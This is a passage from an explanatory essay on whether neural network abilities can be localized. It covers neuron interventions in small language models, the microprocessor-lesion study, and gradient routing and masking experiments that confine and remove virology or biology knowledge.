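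If the neurons' activations had only been replaced with zero, the group would have passed every usual check. Zeroing it had far more effect than zeroing random neurons, the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, and zeroing the group also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One would expect the effect to carry over to new questions if the neurons do the same thing on every question.

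Yavuz's second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" He took the activations of 12 neurons from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and inserted them while the model answered the full question. This usually made the model prefer the answer to the first step, "Simba". Inserting the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

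| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the full group switched the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that switched it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Of the switched questions, those with two non-overlapping subsets that each switched the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median share of the margin removed, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
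| Median share of the margin removed, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A loss of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong answer. It was rarely necessary to use all 12 neurons, and in many cases either of two separate subsets was enough. The groups worked just as well when Yavuz reworded a question, but had little effect on questions about other subjects. Each group is therefore specific to one chain of facts, unlike the neurons in his first experiment.

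Two separate subsets of neurons can each switch an answer simply because the effects of individual neurons add up, without one subset being a backup for the other. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons will switch the answer, so two groups with no neurons in common can each do it. If the margin starts at 4, switching the answer takes nine of the same neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz found that effects roughly added up, and that separate subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 switched questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin, although he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Whether a group is unique therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

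Some of the effect also came from disruption alone. When Yavuz inserted values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. Values from the matching first step reduced it more, both by making "Scar" less likely and by making "Simba" more likely. The neurons seem to carry some information about the first step, but a comparison with random neurons would have overstated how much.

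These models were small, and the interventions affected only the last token of the prompt. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so his results don't show that the original demonstration was wrong, but they show that it would be more informative if it also replaced the neurons' values with values from other questions and reported the effects of smaller subsets of the neurons.

### Single neurons and shared directions

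Goodfire's demonstration came from an essay by Nick Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are easier to understand than researchers believed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he estimates that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

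Part of the increase may come from a looser standard for what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard is too loose. One of the essay's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. Nanda also worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could do something quite different in combination with other neurons.

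Even if Cammarata is right about what neurons respond to, a model may not depend on any one of them. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a small language model in which a quarter of each feed-forward layer consists of explicitly logical units. Each unit combines two signals between 0 and 1 and can respond to "A and B" or to "A but not B". One unit in the first layer was easy to interpret because it separated common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from words with more content.

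Removing that unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity. Removing all 384 such units in the layer together raised the error by 2.23 nats, when the increase should have been less than 0.4 nats if they all mattered as little as that one. The remaining units therefore probably compensate when one is removed, although the readable unit may also have been less important than most.

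Oskin then removed the direction in the layer's output that separates function words from content words, which removed every unit's contribution to it at once. This increased the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. He concludes that the model uses these features but spreads each one over many units.

The ratios may exaggerate how much these directions matter. Removing a random direction probably does very little harm, so 148 times that harm could still be small. A fairer control would be another direction along which the layer's output varies just as much. The model also has only 125 million parameters and unusual feed-forward layers, so the result is only tentative evidence about ordinary models.

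In Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers, removing a single unit reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. When they trained a network with dropout on one layer, every unit in that layer became less important to any one class, and units in the layer before it became more important. A network may therefore concentrate a feature in a few units or spread it over many, so experimenters have to test both single units and directions to find out which.

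Claims about location are best supported when they name a group or direction, a task and an intervention. For instance, there is good evidence that about 200 neurons carry nearly all of what Llama's feed-forward layers contribute to agreement in four kinds of sentence, as measured by replacing neurons' activations with their averages. There is no comparable evidence that those neurons store the rules of English grammar. Ahmad and colleagues' finding that one or two neurons underlie verdicts of true and false supports a similarly limited claim, about simple statements that the model has to judge in a single word.

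## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can test their methods for finding where a behaviour is stored on a machine that people designed, or on a network they have trained so that an ability ends up in a place they chose. They can then check their answers against the known workings of the system, which they can't do with a brain or an ordinary language model.

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory argued that if a radio starts to howl after a part is removed, the part was not necessarily a howl-suppressor. For example, the part might be a resistor that only sets the amplification. With the resistor in place, a little of the radio's output might leak back into its input and return at 80% of its strength on each pass, so that it dies away. If removing the resistor increases the amplification and the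 leak returns at 110%, it will grow with every pass until the radio howls.

Gregory thought neurologists made this mistake when they saw a new symptom in a patient who had lost brain tissue and concluded that the tissue had been preventing it. He pointed out that the remaining parts make up a different system, in which each part works differently. He still accepted that vision and memory have their own places in the brain, at least "very, very broadly".

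Repeating the experiment wouldn't correct the mistake, because the radio would howl every time. To avoid it, an experimenter has to know what the resistor does for the rest of the circuit. The same problem arose with the finches whose song degraded when researchers silenced Nif, although Nif supplied none of the song's essential information.

### Three games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. A simulation based on that wiring could run the original games.

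Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. The simulation started each game and ran it for ten seconds without anyone playing. The researchers then "lesioned" each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
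| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the third row carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which operations they need. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that each of these transistors is specific to one game, and call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording describe this conclusion as "grossly misleading".

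An invented example shows how a general-purpose part can look specialized. Suppose that Donkey Kong adds 3 and 1 when it starts, and Space Invaders adds 2 and 1. In binary, these sums are 11 + 01 and 10 + 01, and only the first needs a carry from the right-hand column. If a faulty transistor blocks that carry, the chip gets 2 instead of 4 for the first sum but still gets 3 for the second. Only Donkey Kong fails, but the transistor does the same job for any program that needs the carry, so another game might fail without it too.

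Correlations were misleading as well. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip drew each pixel of Space Invaders, and compared the counts with the pixel's brightness. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness, and some were most active at one particular level, as a sensory neuron might be. The researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five they presented was directly related to brightness. They think the correlation probably arose because the game passes through different stages. If both the picture and the chip's calculations change from one stage to the next, a transistor's activity can track brightness without influencing it.

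Some of their other analyses revealed part of how the chip works. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and found that some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. They also tested whether past activity in one area of the chip helped to predict activity in another. This test correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results build up, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

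### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from processors to brains. A small team designed the chip, while brains evolved. Neurons work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains are more redundant and can reorganize after damage. Most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, as should its single type of transistor and lack of randomness. But the researchers say that a mammal's brain is much more specialized than the chip. Failing to find specialized parts in the chip is therefore little evidence that brains have none.

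The experiment might have worked better with other behaviours. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Damage that stopped only addition could then have pointed to the adder. Their measure was also coarse, because it recorded only whether a game drew its first frame. In Zhou and colleagues' image classifier, overall accuracy, a similarly coarse measure, barely revealed the importance of the unit that responded to beds.

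Larger lesions could also help. Jonas and Kording concede that disabling the console's whole graphics chip might roughly separate its functions, but they object to calling this "understanding". They are right that knowing where something happens doesn't explain how. But their concession means that lesions can correctly locate a behaviour when it is well matched to the part disabled.

The counts also depend on the lesioning method, which forced each transistor on. If a transistor is normally on throughout the start of a game, forcing it on changes nothing, even if the game would fail with it off. Some of the 1,565 transistors with no effect may therefore be necessary. Forcing each transistor off as well would have revealed them, just as replacing a neuron's activation with different values can reveal different roles.

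The chip also differs from a language model in that it reads its program from memory outside itself, so even a perfect search of its transistors would not have found the program for Donkey Kong. A language model has no separate program for each task, and what it has learned is in its weights. The "Donkey Kong transistor" shows why a part shouldn't be named after the behaviour that fails without it, but it doesn't show that a search for stored knowledge in a network must fail.

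### Training an ability into a chosen place

For a closer comparison, researchers can decide in advance which parts of a network will learn something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how networks learn from their errors. For each example, ordinary training calculates how quickly the error would rise if a given weight increased. This rate is the weight's *gradient*, *g*, and training moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. In simplified form, gradient routing adds a mask, *m*:

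change in weight = −*η* × *m* × *g*

The constant *η* sets the size of the step. The mask is usually 1 for weights that may learn from the example and 0 for the others. If two weights have gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and *η* is 0.1, ordinary training changes them by −0.05 and +0.02. With a mask of 0 on the second weight, only the first changes, but both still help produce the network's answer.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on the numbers to encourage each half to specialize. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The second half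 therefore lacked most of the information about those digits, which is stronger evidence of separation than a failure of the original decoder would have been.

They then trained a language model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated these neurons. They trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair general damage, then tried to restore its virology knowledge with 20 steps on two virology documents. They measured *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts text less well.

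| Text | Rise in loss after ablation | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The ablation initially harmed performance on general text more than on virology text. An experimenter who stopped at that point would have concluded that these neurons had no special connection with virology, even though training had directed virology to them. The greater harm to performance on virology text appeared only after the rest of the model had readjusted, much as a brain lesion's specific effects can become clearer once diaschisis has worn off. By then the harm was modest, with a 0.182 rise in loss that makes perplexity about 20% worse, compared with about 3% for general text.

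The model's performance on general text got worse because Cloud and colleagues had restricted the learning of virology to certain neurons but had not stopped the model from using those neurons for other subjects.

An experiment on a smaller model compared routing with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of unwanted text. The target was children's stories that mention trees or forests. Retraining on 64 of these stories undid most of RMU's effect. The routed model did worse than the RMU model on such stories after the same retraining, but it had also become worse at other stories. After correcting for this, the two methods were about equally resistant to retraining when all the target stories were labelled. This first version of routing therefore localised the ability but did not make its removal especially durable.

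### Keeping everything else out

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues made the separation stricter with a method called *selective gradient masking*. They reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and divided the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved parts during the run | What learns from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Working normally | Only the reserved parts |
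| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | Only the rest of the model |
| Unlabelled | Working normally | The whole model |

The second group trains the model without the reserved parts, so that it doesn't come to depend on them for everything else. The method also fixes a flaw in the original, in which Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. That prevents updates to a neuron's reading weights but not to its writing weights. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then discard those for any weight that shouldn't change.

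The researchers tested the method on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved one in 32 attention heads and one in 64 neurons for biology. After they set these parts to zero, the model predicted biology articles less well than a model trained without any biology articles, but it kept more knowledge of related subjects. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain some biology, so the model trained without biology articles may have learned the subject from them.

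This also made the model slightly worse in general, by about as much as 5% less training would. An analysis of individual tokens showed that the loss had risen across biology text as a whole, not just on a few very badly predicted words.

Retraining showed the clearest difference between masking and ordinary unlearning. The masked model took seven times as long to relearn biology as a model treated with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. It needed about 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model trained on the related subjects but not on biology articles.

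The masked model's general weakness might have slowed its relearning a little. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained models of similar general ability, its later progress matched that of the model trained on everything except the biology articles. But the model trained without those articles had also relearned far more slowly than the RMU-treated model, so general weakness is unlikely to explain the gap between masking and RMU. These results are good signs that setting the reserved parts to zero removed most of what the model had learned about biology, although they come from small models and measure prediction loss, not what the models could do.

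### How related learning joins the chosen place

Researchers cannot label every relevant piece of text, but what a model learns from unlabelled text tends to end up in the chosen place too. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one model, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

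They suggest that the labelled examples build useful features in the chosen part of the network, and that these features then help predict related text, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This seems to require that the chosen part also help predict the unlabelled text. When they used an older design, in which labelled and unlabelled stories passed through separate modules, the wrong module learned about trees from the unlabelled stories.

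Shilov and colleagues measured how much learning escapes the parts of a model reserved for it. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving parts of it for Spanish but leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they removed those parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. It had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of their effect had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, but they tested none with more than 64 million parameters.

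They also turned off all masking in a trained model and measured which weights further training on each language would change. Spanish text would mainly change the parts reserved for Spanish, so the division would partly persist without masking.

### What this implies for ordinary training

These experiments show that a transformer can store much of its information about a subject in a small part of the network. The architecture therefore doesn't require every ability to be spread across the whole network.

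But the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such places. Ordinary training doesn't confine biology to certain weights or train the rest of the model to work without them. Absorption alone might cause some concentration, if the parts that first learn something useful about a subject attract later learning about it. But other subjects could use the same parts, as they seem to have done in the virology experiment, where ablation did more harm to the model's performance on general text.

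Even with strict masking, the reserved parts probably don't store everything the model needs to predict biology text well, though they may be necessary for it. The task also requires grammar and general vocabulary, which the rest of the model learns.

Finding where a trained network stores an ability is a different problem from training a network to store it in a chosen place. Cloud and colleagues suggest that models relearn pruned concepts so quickly because it is very hard to identify the exact part of an ordinary network that performs a task. Another possibility is that the ability has no compact location, and fast relearning alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

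*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extended routing to larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions, and up to 32 billion in fine-tuning on examples. The researchers routed new learning into small modules added to an already trained model and kept its original weights frozen. This controls where the model learns a new behaviour but does not show where it stored its earlier abilities.

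### Testing the search methods

Researchers can also test localization methods directly on a network with a planted ability. They run a method without giving it the ability's location, then count how many of the right parts it finds.

Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia ran two tests of localization methods in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). In one, they injected new information into a small set of weights and checked whether each method could find it. In the other, they removed the neurons that the methods selected for text that a model had memorized during ordinary training. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other text too. The neurons a method finds for one passage are therefore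 not always specific to that passage.

Researchers have also built small models with known circuits to test methods for finding circuits. *MIB* (2025) compares such methods on a collection of these models, called InterpBench, and on ordinary models, where nobody knows the full circuit. On InterpBench, researchers can calculate an AUROC for how well a method's scores separate the circuit's parts from the rest of the model. In ordinary models, they have to judge a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and more than one circuit might do that.

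The same approach could settle part of the dispute about hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues recommend evaluating detection and localization separately. An experimenter could use masking to train a habit of inventing answers into 64 known neurons per layer, confirm by removal and retraining that the habit depends on them, and then run the L1 probe that Gao and colleagues used. If the probe mostly selected other neurons that carry the same signal, it would have failed at localization, even if it predicted false answers accurately. If it found the right neurons, the result would be encouraging but less conclusive, because a habit deliberately confined to a few neurons may be much easier to find than one learned in ordinary training.
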